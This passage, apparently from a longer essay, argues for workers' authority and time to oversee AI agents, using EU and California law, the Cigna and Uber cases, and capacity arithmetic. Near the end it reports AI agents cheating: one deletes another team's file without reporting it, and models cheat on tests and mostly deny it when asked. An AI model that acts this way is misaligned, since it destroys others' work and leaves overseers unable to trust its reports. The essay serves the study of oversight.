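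Article 14's requirement is close to the second condition, but it concerns the product. A provider can comply fully by selling an insurer software with a working stop button, even if the insurer then forbids its staff to use it.

Article 26 of the act, as published on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires deployers, here the employers, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The mention of authority is useful to overseers, but the article does not define the word. A natural reading is that overseers must have whatever authority they need to do the job. Under Article 14, an overseer should be able to interrupt the system, so an employer that makes her ask first has arguably not given her enough authority. No court has ruled on this, because the duty does not apply yet.

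Article 26(1) requires deployers to take measures to use the system according to its instructions, and the provider must describe its oversight measures in those instructions. If they call for an overseer who can halt the system alone, the employer has to follow them. The provider can therefore indirectly give a worker this authority even if her employer objects.

Article 26(3) leaves employers free to decide how they arrange their staff and resources when they put these oversight measures into practice. An employer might cite this freedom to justify one overseer for 40 agents, or a rule that all stops go through a supervisor. It lets the employer choose how to give an overseer authority, but hardly lets it withhold that authority. The same paragraph leaves the deployer's other duties under EU and national law unchanged. An insurer that deploys an AI system, for example, cannot treat compliance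 with the AI Act as a substitute for the risk assessment that workplace safety law requires.

The act gives the overseer little help enforcing any of this herself. Crowell & Moring's *Artificial Intelligence and Human Resources in the EU* (2026), a law firm's guide for employers, notes that anyone may complain to a national market surveillance authority about a breach, but that the act creates no private right to sue. Article 26(5) requires the employer to suspend a system that presents a risk, but does not specify who in the company must do it. By contrast, the EU's Platform Work Directive, which covers gig platforms, expressly mentions authority to override automated decisions and protects the people who use that authority.

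### AI literacy after the 2026 amendment

The first condition, that the worker knows she may stop the system, depends partly on training, which Article 4 covers as AI literacy. The article used to require providers and deployers to ensure "to their best extent" that their staff knew enough about AI (quoted by Crowell & Moring, May 2026). The Digital Omnibus on AI replaced this requirement in July. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, now describes the duty on its *AI literacy* page as taking measures "to support the development of AI literacy" of everyone who operates or uses AI systems on the organisation's behalf, including contractors.

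AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026), a notice from a German learning platform for AI, says that employers must still act but need not guarantee that each person reaches a certain level, a change it welcomes as pragmatic. The change probably weakens the duty less than the new verb suggests, since the earlier wording, "to their best extent", didn't require a guarantee either. But an overseer whose employer gave her a poor course now has a weaker complaint, because the employer can cite the course as support and need not show that she learned enough from it.

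Article 4 applies more widely than Articles 14 and 26, covering every AI system, including chatbots, in any sector and at organisations of any size. But it concerns only literacy, which the act defines as the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way and to recognise its risks. An insurer could teach the handler about hallucinated facts and biased data without telling her whether she may switch the agents off.

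### Most workers who run AI fall outside the high-risk rules

Articles 14 and 26 cover only high-risk systems. These are AI in regulated products and systems for the uses listed in Annex III of the act, such as screening job applicants, assessing people's credit, marking exams and dispatching ambulances. The list covers insurance only for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, so it doesn't include agents that settle claims for burst pipes.

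Most office assistants and coding agents are not classed as high-risk. The high-risk categories are based on dangers to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, not the size of a commercial loss, so a coding agent can take down a company's billing system for a day without being high-risk. Even a system with a listed use can be exempt if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, unless it profiles people.

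Whether a worker has a legal claim to this authority depends more on how the software is used than on the software itself. If a manager uses a general office assistant to rank job applicants, the assistant becomes a high-risk system, and the employer may take on the provider's duties as well as its own. The recruiter who checks those rankings would then have a legal claim to the authority to overrule or stop it, but a colleague who uses the same assistant for invoices would not.

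The recruiter also has to wait for this authority. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Omnibus, gives 2 December 2027 as the new starting date for Annex III systems, instead of 2 August 2026. A system already on the EU market by then must comply only if someone substantially modifies it later, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private employer that installs applicant-screening software in November 2027 could therefore keep it for years without owing its recruiters any authority under the act. Software built on language models changes often, so many of these systems should come under the rules sooner, but vendors and regulators may disagree about which updates are substantial.

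An older law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives the claims handler some authority to overrule the agents. Under Article 22, a customer can generally demand that a person intervene when an insurer makes a fully automated decision with serious effects on them. In 2018 guidelines, the EU's data protection authorities said that meaningful oversight requires someone with "the authority and competence to change the decision". So if the agents refuse a claim and the customer contests it, the handler who reviews it must be able to overturn the refusal. She has this authority only because the customer has a right to human intervention, and it doesn't let her stop the agents from refusing later claims.

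### California's SB 947

California's No Robo Bosses Act (SB 947) focuses on workers whom software judges. Governor Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), a press release from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes it as the first law of its kind in the US. The act is relevant to overseers because it requires a human to review the software's output before an employer dismisses a worker.

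The enacted text of *SB 947*, reproduced by GovBuddy (2026), bars employers from relying solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies primarily on the system's output must "direct a human to corroborate the decision", using the data behind the output or other evidence such as personnel files, the employee's work or witness interviews. If the employer cannot corroborate the output, or the reviewer concludes that it is "inaccurate, incomplete, or misleading", the employer may not use it for that decision.

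Earlier drafts described the reviewer's job differently. LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2025) contains the text of the predecessor bill, SB 7, which the legislature passed and the governor vetoed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026) analyses the June version.

| Version | What the reviewer had to do | What power the reviewer had |
|---|---|---|
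| SB 7, March 2025 | Investigate and compile supporting information; a second reviewer heard appeals | The appeal reviewer had "sufficient authority, discretion, and resources" and could overturn the decision |
| SB 7, vetoed in 2025 | Review the output and any other relevant information | None stated, and no appeal |
| SB 947, June 2026 | Carry out an independent investigation | A finding that the output was wrong barred its use |
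| SB 947, as enacted | Corroborate the decision | A finding that the output is wrong bars its use |

The change from investigating to corroborating is unfortunate, because a person told to corroborate a decision knows which answer her boss expects. The notice that the employer must then send to the dismissed worker also has to state that a human corroborated the output, which is true only if she agreed with it.

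Still, the enacted law gives the reviewer more authority than the vetoed bill would have. Once an HR officer concludes that the software's finding is misleading, the law bars the employer from using it. She doesn't need a manager's agreement, which meets the third condition for that one output, and nothing in the law lets a manager overrule her. An employer might try to get around this by choosing a more compliant reviewer next time or by dismissing the worker on other evidence.

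The law does not specify what rank, training or working time she needs to reach a conclusion, or whether she may report to the manager who wants the dismissal. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), written for employers shortly before the governor signed, recommends a trained decision-maker and a documented review. Employers would be wise to follow that advice, though the law does not require the training.

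SB 947 also does not let the reviewer stop the system. If she finds the same error in ten files, she can block those ten outputs, but the software will go on flagging people for dismissal. It covers only discipline and dismissal, so it does nothing for the reviewer of a claims agent, a coding agent or a hiring tool. The penalty is $500 per violation, and according to McNerney's office only public officials can enforce the law. It does favour scrutiny in one respect, because once someone has shown that an employer used such a system in a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove that it followed the rules or did not rely primarily on the system.

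### What California counts as human involvement

A second set of California rules comes nearer to a definition of authority. The state's privacy regulations, which the California Privacy Protection Agency's board approved in July 2025, give people rights when a business uses technology to make a significant decision about them without human involvement. Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits* (2025) sets out what involvement means. The reviewer must:

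- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis

Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply. During the rulemaking, commenters asked the California Privacy Protection Agency to add that reviewers must have sufficient "authority, resources, and time". The agency declined, replying in *FSOR Appendix B* that a duty to analyse the output already includes "devoting the necessary time and resources". This helps overseers because, on the agency's reading, a business that gives its reviewer eight seconds per case would have no human involvement. But a reply to a comment carries less weight than the text of a rule, and a reviewer is unlikely to have heard of the reply.

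The agency also rejected a proposal from businesses that a reviewer need only know how to analyse outputs "when appropriate", without looking at each result. It accepted, however, that the reviewer need not read all the information that exists. It replied that AI agents are covered like any other technology if a business uses them to make a significant decision without human involvement.

This rule also does not cover the claims handler, because the California Privacy Protection Agency removed insurance from the list of significant decisions. The agency did so to simplify matters for businesses, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*. The list still includes areas such as lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare.

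The rule does not require a business to give anyone authority over a decision. But if a business does so, that decision is exempt from the duties that come with automated decisions, including notifying the people affected and letting them opt out. This can encourage employers to create reviewers with real power, or reviewers who only appear to have it in an audit. Some commenters told the agency that businesses had already used minimal human involvement to avoid New York City's law on automated hiring tools. The agency answered that a business cannot certify itself out of the rules. That is true in law, but someone would still have to check whether the reviewers have real power.

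### Does human oversight legitimise bad systems?

Ben Green made the general version of that complaint in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and argued that people cannot reliably do what the policies expect of them, so the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable without fixing them. Officials feel safe adopting a system because a person is watching it. When the system does harm, agencies and vendors can blame that person, so the law in effect requires a moral crumple zone.

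His first point is a stronger argument against this authority than employers' objections are. In research that Green reviews, people accepted wrong recommendations but also overrode correct ones. When a system is usually right, overrides can add more errors than they fix. Suppose the agents get 1% of 10,000 claims wrong, and the handler, who is good at her job, spots 90 of the 100 errors and objects to only 5% of the correct decisions. She will override 585 decisions, of which 495, or 85%, were right.

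This is a reason to distinguish between two kinds of override. The worker should be free to hold a payment for another look whenever she has a doubt, because the customer only has to wait a short time. Replacing a payment with a refusal can do real damage, so a second look at those cases makes sense. The figures don't count against interruption in the same way, because a stop changes no decision. They do suggest that the insurer should record her overrides, check the results, and not treat a high override rate as proof of good oversight.

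Replies to Green have mostly accepted that bare oversight fails and tried to specify what would make it work. Sarah Sterz, Kevin Baum and colleagues, in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), argue that an overseer is effective only if she has:

- enough causal power over the system and its effects
- suitable access to knowledge about the situation
- self-control
- intentions that fit the role

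The four-part test above covers only the first of these. A handler can pass it and still not know that the policy wording has changed, or be too tired to care by four in the afternoon. Her employer also partly controls her intentions. If her bonus depends on how many claims her agents settle, she has a financial reason not to stop them.

Sterz and colleagues also argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she is morally responsible for the outcome and has fitting intentions. If they are right, the argument from control is stronger, because most of the conditions that would make it fair to blame her would also let her prevent the harm.

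Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), point out that the act requires providers to enable overseers to be aware of automation bias, although much of the bias comes from the work setting. Awareness is also a modest goal, because a worker can know that she tends to trust the machine too much and still do so. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that technical standards should draw on research into how people work with AI and hold deployers to account as well as providers.

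None of this refutes Green, because a list of conditions for effective oversight is not evidence that any workplace meets them. Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm before they adopt it, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and would put that justification to democratic review. A private insurer has no electorate, but it could apply the first part by using drills and records of past stops and overrides to show that its handlers can catch the errors it relies on them to catch. If it can't show this, it should either take away the agents' power to make payments or accept the losses itself, and it should not describe the handler as a safeguard in either case.

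### A junior employee who stops everything

Suppose an insurer has 50 claims handlers who each run four AI agents, and together the agents settle 3,000 claims an hour. A trainee in her second week notices three payments to the same bank account under different customers' names. The customers may be relatives who share an account, or a fault may be sending money to the wrong people across the whole company. Nobody senior is at their desk. Should she be able to stop all 200 agents?

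Suppose there is roughly a 10% chance that she has found a real fault, that such a fault would misdirect 2% of all payments, and that the average payment is €1,500 and can't be recovered. The agents would settle 1,500 claims in the half hour before a manager can look into it. A real fault would therefore lose the insurer 30 payments, or €45,000. The expected loss from carrying on is €4,500, or €3 for each claim that stopping would delay. She should stop the agents even though she is probably wrong, because a customer who has waited a week for money to fix a ceiling will hardly notice another half hour.

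The same calculation would give a very different result for a system that approves card payments in shops. Stopping it for half an hour could leave thousands of people unable to buy food or petrol, and a trainee's 10% suspicion would not justify that.

So the employer should decide in advance how far each person's authority reaches. Under the argument from control, it should at least cover the systems that person answers for. The trainee answers for her own four agents, so she must be able to stop them without asking. She does not answer for the other 196, and the insurer can reasonably want a more experienced person to decide whether to stop those, as long as that person is reachable within minutes. The insurer also has to choose what happens if nobody responds in that time. For claims, where delay does little harm, her stop should take effect by default.

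Toyota's car factories have long used a similar arrangement. Any worker on the line can pull a cord when something looks wrong. This calls a team leader, and the line stops only if the problem isn't solved before the car reaches a fixed point. Most pulls therefore disrupt production very little, which is why the company can let everyone make them. An insurer could copy this by having the trainee's signal hold all new payments for ten minutes while the agents keep preparing files.

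Employers may worry that workers will abuse the power to stop an AI system, for instance by halting agents during a pay dispute. A log of who stopped what, and why, addresses most of this concern. Employers can discipline workers who stop a system in bad faith without punishing those who make an honest mistake, and the log helps distinguish between them.

### When stopping is dangerous

An ambulance service uses AI to rank emergency calls and send out crews. A dispatcher notices that it keeps ranking stroke patients too low, perhaps because their relatives describe the symptoms vaguely. Some of these patients will wait too long if she leaves the system on, but if she stops it, 40 open calls will lose their ranking, and the room has only two dispatchers, down from eight.

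This system is on the Annex III list, so Article 14 will eventually apply to it, though an existing system at a public ambulance service may not have to comply until August 2030. The article rightly requires that the system halt "in a safe state", but a shutdown that is safe for the software, with no data lost, may still be unsafe for callers because it leaves 40 people waiting for an ambulance.

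The dispatcher needs options besides leaving the system on or shutting it down. She could move the stroke calls up by hand, an override that should never require permission. She could also switch the system to a mode where it still suggests a crew for each call but a person has to confirm it, or return to ranking calls with the fixed list of questions that dispatchers used before. Either change stops the system from acting alone without cutting off service to callers, so she should be free to make it immediately. The service can fairly require a duty supervisor to agree to a complete shutdown, provided that one is always in the room.

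All this depends on decisions the employer made long before the bad morning. Someone must have built the fallback mode, and the dispatchers must practise in it, or they will be in the same position as the Air France pilots who suddenly had to fly by hand. Staffing matters as much as software. When the service cut the room from eight dispatchers to two, it took away most of her authority to stop the system, even if the button stayed on her screen, because no one was left to take over the work.

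Some employers will conclude that a system has become too important to stop. That may be defensible, but they should write the decision down and tell the overseer, and they cannot afterwards blame her for leaving the system on.

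## Enough time to oversee an AI system

A claims handler may have full authority to stop her AI agents and still miss most of their mistakes because she has no time to read the files. Her employer has to pay her for oversight time and count it toward her targets. If her target is the same whether or not she checks files, she has no oversight time, because every file she opens puts her further behind.

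To check a claim, a handler who oversees AI agents has to open the file, compare the invoice with the policy and work out for herself whether the sum is right. Employers can mistake her presence, availability or approval for this work. She may be at her desk while the agents run but on the phone to a customer. If she relies on alerts, she hears only about problems that somebody programmed the software to flag. If she clicks "approve" on each payment, the insurer's record shows who approved it but not whether she read the file.

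### The capacity condition

An employer can find out with simple arithmetic whether its overseer has enough time. The capacity condition is:

agents × outputs per agent per hour × share checked × minutes per check ≤ minutes available per hour

The handler's four agents settle 15 claims an hour each. If a proper check takes three minutes, checking every claim would take 4 × 15 × 3 = 180 minutes of work each hour. She has 60, so she can check at most 20 claims an hour, a third of the total, and only if she does nothing else. If phone calls and notes take a quarter of her time, she can check 15.

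Suppose the agents get 2% of claims wrong, which makes 1.2 errors an hour. If she checks a random third of the claims, the files she opens will contain about 0.4 of those errors. If she recognises 80% of the errors she sees, she catches 0.32 an hour, and the other 0.88 go through. Over an eight-hour day, she stops two or three wrong decisions and misses about seven.

Ten of every eleven errors that go through are in files she never had time to open. Working more carefully would help only with errors in the files she did open. If the insurer disciplines her for errors in the unopened files, it is blaming her for its own staffing decision.

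### Fitting the work to the hour

The insurer can change any term in the formula. It could hire two more handlers to check the rest, or change what this handler is asked to cover. The table gives hourly figures under the same assumptions about errors and checks.

| Arrangement | Claims settled | Claims checked | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four agents, random third checked | 60 | 20 | 0.32 | 0.88 |
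| Four agents, riskiest third checked | 60 | 20 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| One agent, everything checked | 15 | 15 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Four agents slowed to five claims an hour each, everything checked | 20 | 20 | 0.32 | 0.08 |

The second row assumes that the riskiest third of claims contains 70% of the errors. Checking those claims first more than doubles the errors she catches in the same time, so an employer that cannot check everything should normally do it. But this works only for risks that somebody has thought of. A filter for large or unusual claims would have passed every wrong payment that followed the change in policy wording, so she should also check some claims at random.

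Slowing the agents reduces the number of errors she misses from nearly 15 per 1,000 claims to 4, because the agents no longer settle claims that nobody reads. It doesn't help her catch more errors than she did when she read a random third of them.

The insurer cannot plan for her to be busy all the time, because some files take ten minutes and claims may arrive in bursts after a storm. If claims arrive at random and check times vary widely around an average of three minutes, a standard formula from queueing theory puts the average wait before she opens a file at three minutes multiplied by *u*/(1 − *u*), where *u* is the share of her time spent checking. The average wait is 3 minutes when checking takes up half her time, 12 minutes at 80%, 27 minutes at 90% and nearly an hour at 95%. At 100%, the average wait keeps growing.

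Steadier arrivals would shorten these waits, but the waits would still climb steeply near full load. Customers also wait if payments need her approval first, while a fault has longer to spread before she sees it if the agents pay before she checks. She will also be tempted to clear the queue by reading less of each file, and no staffing plan will show that. To keep her checking load to about 80%, an insurer would give her 16 claims an hour, roughly what one agent produces.

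### Cigna: 1.2 seconds a claim

In 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had a $350 blood test that confirmed he lacked vitamin D. The health insurer Cigna refused to pay, saying in a letter that the test was not "medically necessary". The letter carried the signature of a Cigna medical director, one of the doctors who review claims for the company. The investigative news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023, with The Capitol Forum, that the same doctor had rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022.

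She could do so because of a system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. Cigna had listed the illnesses for which it would pay for each test or treatment. Software flagged the claims that did not match the list, and medical directors signed the denials in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. Internal documents showed that the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Insurance rules in many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

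Clearing 300,000 cases takes 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each, but would take 15,000 hours at three minutes each, about two months' work for 45 full-time doctors. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that manual reviews would mean hiring many more medical directors and that this was "not efficient". Each month Cigna sent its medical directors a scorecard of how fast they had cleared PxDx cases, so their targets were based on the number of cases they signed and made no allowance for the time it takes to read a file.

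Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that PxDx let doctors reject claims without examining them. It said the system speeds up payment for routine screenings by automatically approving correctly coded claims, and that no patient goes without care because reviews take place after treatment.

If the list is right, matching two codes needs no medical judgement, and a doctor who read every file would add little. But then the insurer should issue the denial as an automated one, because patients will take a doctor's signature to mean that somebody exercised judgement. The list was also wrong about van Terheyden. Seven months after his test, an independent reviewer found that it had been justified, and Cigna paid. One case does not show how many of the 300,000 denials were mistakes, and appeals were unlikely to reveal it, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

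Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) found that three of the six patients could not sue over PxDx, because Cigna produced evidence that the system had not reviewed their claims and they offered no evidence that it had. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reported that the judge also dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits but allowed the patients to amend it. According to MLex's *Cigna must face trimmed US case over use of AI* (2025), Cigna still has to answer the allegation that it broke the terms of its health plans by leaving medical decisions to an algorithm. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an algorithm.

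By August 2026, two of the named patients remained in the case. In a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), the two sides proposed a schedule, running from 29 October 2026 to 15 March 2027, for filing their arguments about whether the case can go ahead as a class action. An earlier order had set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar class action is under way in Connecticut, so a court may eventually decide whether 1.2 seconds is long enough to count as a review.

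### Uber: a whole trip to watch one car

Cigna's doctors had about a second for each case, whereas Rafaela Vasquez's only job was to watch one car. She sat in the driver's seat of an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, to take over if its self-driving software failed. On the evening of 18 March 2018, the car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Vasquez was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television programme. She looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. An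 attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, and the NTSB concluded that this would probably have been enough time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It also listed the company's failures as contributing causes:

- inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks
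- ineffective oversight of its operators
- no adequate way of dealing with automation complacency, the loss of attention that comes from watching a system that rarely fails

Uber used to put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. About five months before the crash, it gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. It had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving because Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, and its braking avoided the collision in 17 of them. Uber's own software would not brake in an emergency if braking could only soften the impact, and relied on the operator instead. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings.

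Vasquez had completed the same route in automated mode 73 times. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures when a system seldom fails, and concludes that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth found a similar problem in a task without automation. He asked people to watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps, and they missed more of them after the first half hour.

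Prosecutors announced in March 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019) reported. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday (2023). Under the plea agreement, the conviction could become a misdemeanour if she completed probation, ABC15 reported.

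Visual Expert, a website about human factors in accidents, calls it "highly surprising" that the NTSB accepted the research on complacency and still named the operator as the probable cause. The criticism is partly fair, although the NTSB does not assign legal blame. But Vasquez was also at fault, because she knew that Uber banned phones and she watched a programme while the car drove on a public road at night. It is fair to conclude that both she and Uber failed, although only she got a criminal record. Uber could have expected some operators to stop paying attention, since it had already caught 18 of them breaking the phone rule in under a year. It also removed the colleague who might have noticed a lapse.

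The crash also shows a limit of the capacity condition. Vasquez had only one car to watch and plenty of time to watch it, so her employer easily met the condition. But an overseer also needs work that keeps her attention on the system.

Uber changed its test drivers' work before it resumed testing self-driving cars in December 2018. It put two people back in each car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, and required a break after two hours. If the person in the driver's seat looked away from the road for several seconds, a camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. Most of these changes would suit a claims handler, who could switch to other work every couple of hours and sometimes settle a claim herself from the start. The camera is harder to justify in an office, where a brief lapse of attention won't kill anyone.

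### What experiments show about checking

The claims example assumes an 80% detection rate, which is much too high for some errors. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a value supposedly produced by an AI system, and had to say whether the value was right. The researchers had planted several kinds of error. Participants caught 82% of misspelt or invented numbers, about 77% of values from the wrong row or column, and 31% of errors that broke one of the definitions on the screen.

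The agents' mistake after the policy wording changed was of this last kind, because the handler could spot it only if she knew the new rule. If she recognised 31% of such errors, she would catch 0.12 an hour, or about one in a working day. The participants were online workers, not insurance specialists, so a trained handler might well do better. But the gap between types of error suggests that an employer should use some of the oversight time to tell her about new rules before she starts checking.

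The form required half of the participants to enter the right value whenever they rejected one. These participants rejected fewer values and let more errors through. Their overall accuracy was no worse (68%, against 66% for the others), because they also rejected fewer correct values. So an insurer that makes its handler explain each refusal in writing, but approve with only a click, should expect more wrong payments and perhaps fewer needless delays. A 75 pence bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect. The bonus was small, but the result fits the idea that many people were already trying and found the task hard.

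People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it, but they also rejected more correct values, so the finding does not mean an employer should staff its claims desk with sceptics.

These participants had no stake in the results. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Several of the nine relied on online workers judging matters they knew little about, such as whether an offender would reoffend. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks that fitted their jobs, and studies that did find bias among such experts found much less of it. This suggests that the claims handler, who knows her trade, is at less risk of automation bias than a new recruit whose manager asks her to supervise agents in a field she has never worked in.

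Even experts can miss what an AI system leaves out. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021), experts marked terms in text, some working with AI suggestions and others without. Those with suggestions rejected most of the ones that had the wrong label. But the typical person with suggestions marked only 58% of the terms that the AI had missed, while the typical person without them marked 74%. If the claims agents miss a second damaged room in the photographs, a handler who checks only what the agents wrote will probably miss it too.

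The evidence is mixed on whether workers rely more on AI when they are rushed. If they do, short checks are even more harmful. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work with AI, reviews earlier experiments, some of which found more reliance under time pressure and others less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise concludes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. Workers need time for oversight either way, because they cannot find errors in files they have not opened.

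People can also trust AI too little. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants who worried about how they looked to others were 4.5 percentage points less likely to follow an AI's recommendations. They replaced advice they knew was 85% accurate with their own answers, which were right about 25% of the time. This is another reason not to reward frequent overrides.

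A low override rate is also hard to interpret. *OmniScribble* (2026) studied eight people making animated drawings with AI help. They accepted most proposals immediately, but five of the eight stepped in at least once, apparently when a correction seemed worth the effort. This was a very small study of a low-stakes task, but it shows why an insurer cannot tell from a handler's approvals alone whether she is reading the files.

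### How often current agents go wrong

How much time is enough depends heavily on the job. Programmers have some of the best evidence, because open-source projects have maintainers who decide which changes to accept, or "merge". Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a test in which maintainers of such projects wrote the tasks and defined what they would merge. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that graders check whether the code works, whether it breaks something else and whether it ignores the project's conventions. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on the newer FrontierCode 2.0 in November 2026, the best result in the comparison that its maker, Anthropic, published with the model.

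When an AI agent writes a difficult change, somebody has to read the code, because automatic tests will not catch everything a maintainer objects to. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, found that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed a well-known set of tests. This does not mean that half of all AI-written code is faulty. The tasks are hard, and the changes came from older agents, from 2024 and 2025, which had no chance to respond to feedback. A programmer at work can ask the agent to try again.

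An agent can also reach its target in a way that its user would never have accepted. Researchers call this reward hacking, or cheating. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents do this on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

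The cheating test covers 20 models. These rates come from Gray Swan, Faisal and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report:

| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
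| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

An insurer shouldn't use these rates directly in its own calculation, because the scenarios were designed to test for cheating and a claims queue may offer fewer chances for it. But the worst model cheated almost 80 times as often as the best, and the employer chooses which model to use. If it picks a cheaper model that needs more checking, it should pay for the extra checks.

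The handler has to check what the agents did and cannot save time by asking them whether they followed the rules. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked.

### How to state the duty

A law or a workplace agreement could set a minimum time for each check. Even a 30-second minimum would rule out a 1.2-second review, and it would be easy to enforce because software records when somebody opens and closes a file. But a handler can leave a file open for three minutes without reading it. In Beck and colleagues' study, the total time a participant took had almost no simple correlation with accuracy. When the researchers allowed for other differences between participants, slower checkers let fewer errors through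 but also rejected more correct values. A single minimum may also not suit every claim, since three minutes may be far too long for a broken window and too short for a house fire.

A minimum time can also easily become a target. In early 2022, Cigna's dashboards listed a "handle time" of four minutes for deciding whether to approve expensive treatment in advance, according to a ProPublica article republished by PNHP, a doctors' organisation. Medical directors complained to a colleague that they could not do the cases that quickly "if you want to do a good job". Four minutes is 200 times as long as 1.2 seconds, but it was still the company's estimate of how quickly they should finish, and some cases needed longer. A worker needs the right to exceed the standard time without it counting against her target.

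A limit on the number of agents per person wouldn't cap the overseer's workload, because some agents work much faster than others. It would be easy to inspect, like the limits on patients per nurse that hospitals in some places already have. But one agent that settles 60 claims an hour needs as much checking as four that settle 15 each, and a vendor could merge four agents into one with a software update. A limit on outputs per overseer would be harder to evade, but it would still have to differ between claims for burst pipes and claims for house fires.

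Audits measure whether the overseer catches errors, which matters most. The insurer can have a second person re-examine a random sample of settled claims, or plant known errors among the files and count how many the handler finds. Planted errors must not reach the payment system, and the handler should know that the insurer uses them. A reliable result needs many cases. If she finds 40 of 50 planted errors, her true detection rate could plausibly be between 67% and 89%. That range is too wide to rank handlers, but results for a whole team would show whether the arrangement works. Using the results for discipline would also give handlers a reason to hunt for planted errors and neglect real ones.

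The capacity condition is a better basis for the duty than any of these alone. The employer would write down the number of agents, their hourly output, the share it expects the overseer to check, and the minutes experienced staff need to do a check properly. It would leave slack for hard cases, show the overseer the figures, and recalculate them whenever it adds an agent or a vendor speeds one up. Audits would test whether the figures are honest. A short minimum time could still be useful as a legal backstop against mass approvals, and a limit on the number of agents could be a useful rule of thumb for a particular job.

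Existing law is seldom this detailed. The EU's Platform Work Directive requires "sufficient human resources" for oversight on gig platforms, and California's SB 947 requires a human to corroborate a dismissal but does not specify how much time that person should have. Regulators could use the capacity condition to decide what "sufficient" means.

### Do better models need less checking?

Checks are often worth their cost. A check is worthwhile if the loss it prevents, on average, exceeds the cost of the handler's time. The average loss prevented is the error rate multiplied by the chance of catching an error and the loss an error would cause. Suppose each wrong payment costs the insurer €1,500 and three minutes of the handler's time costs €2. If 2% of claims are wrong and she catches 80% of the errors, each check prevents an average loss of €24. If a better model got only 0.1% wrong, each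 check would prevent a loss of €1.20, and the insurer would lose money by checking every claim. The break-even point is about one error in 600 claims.

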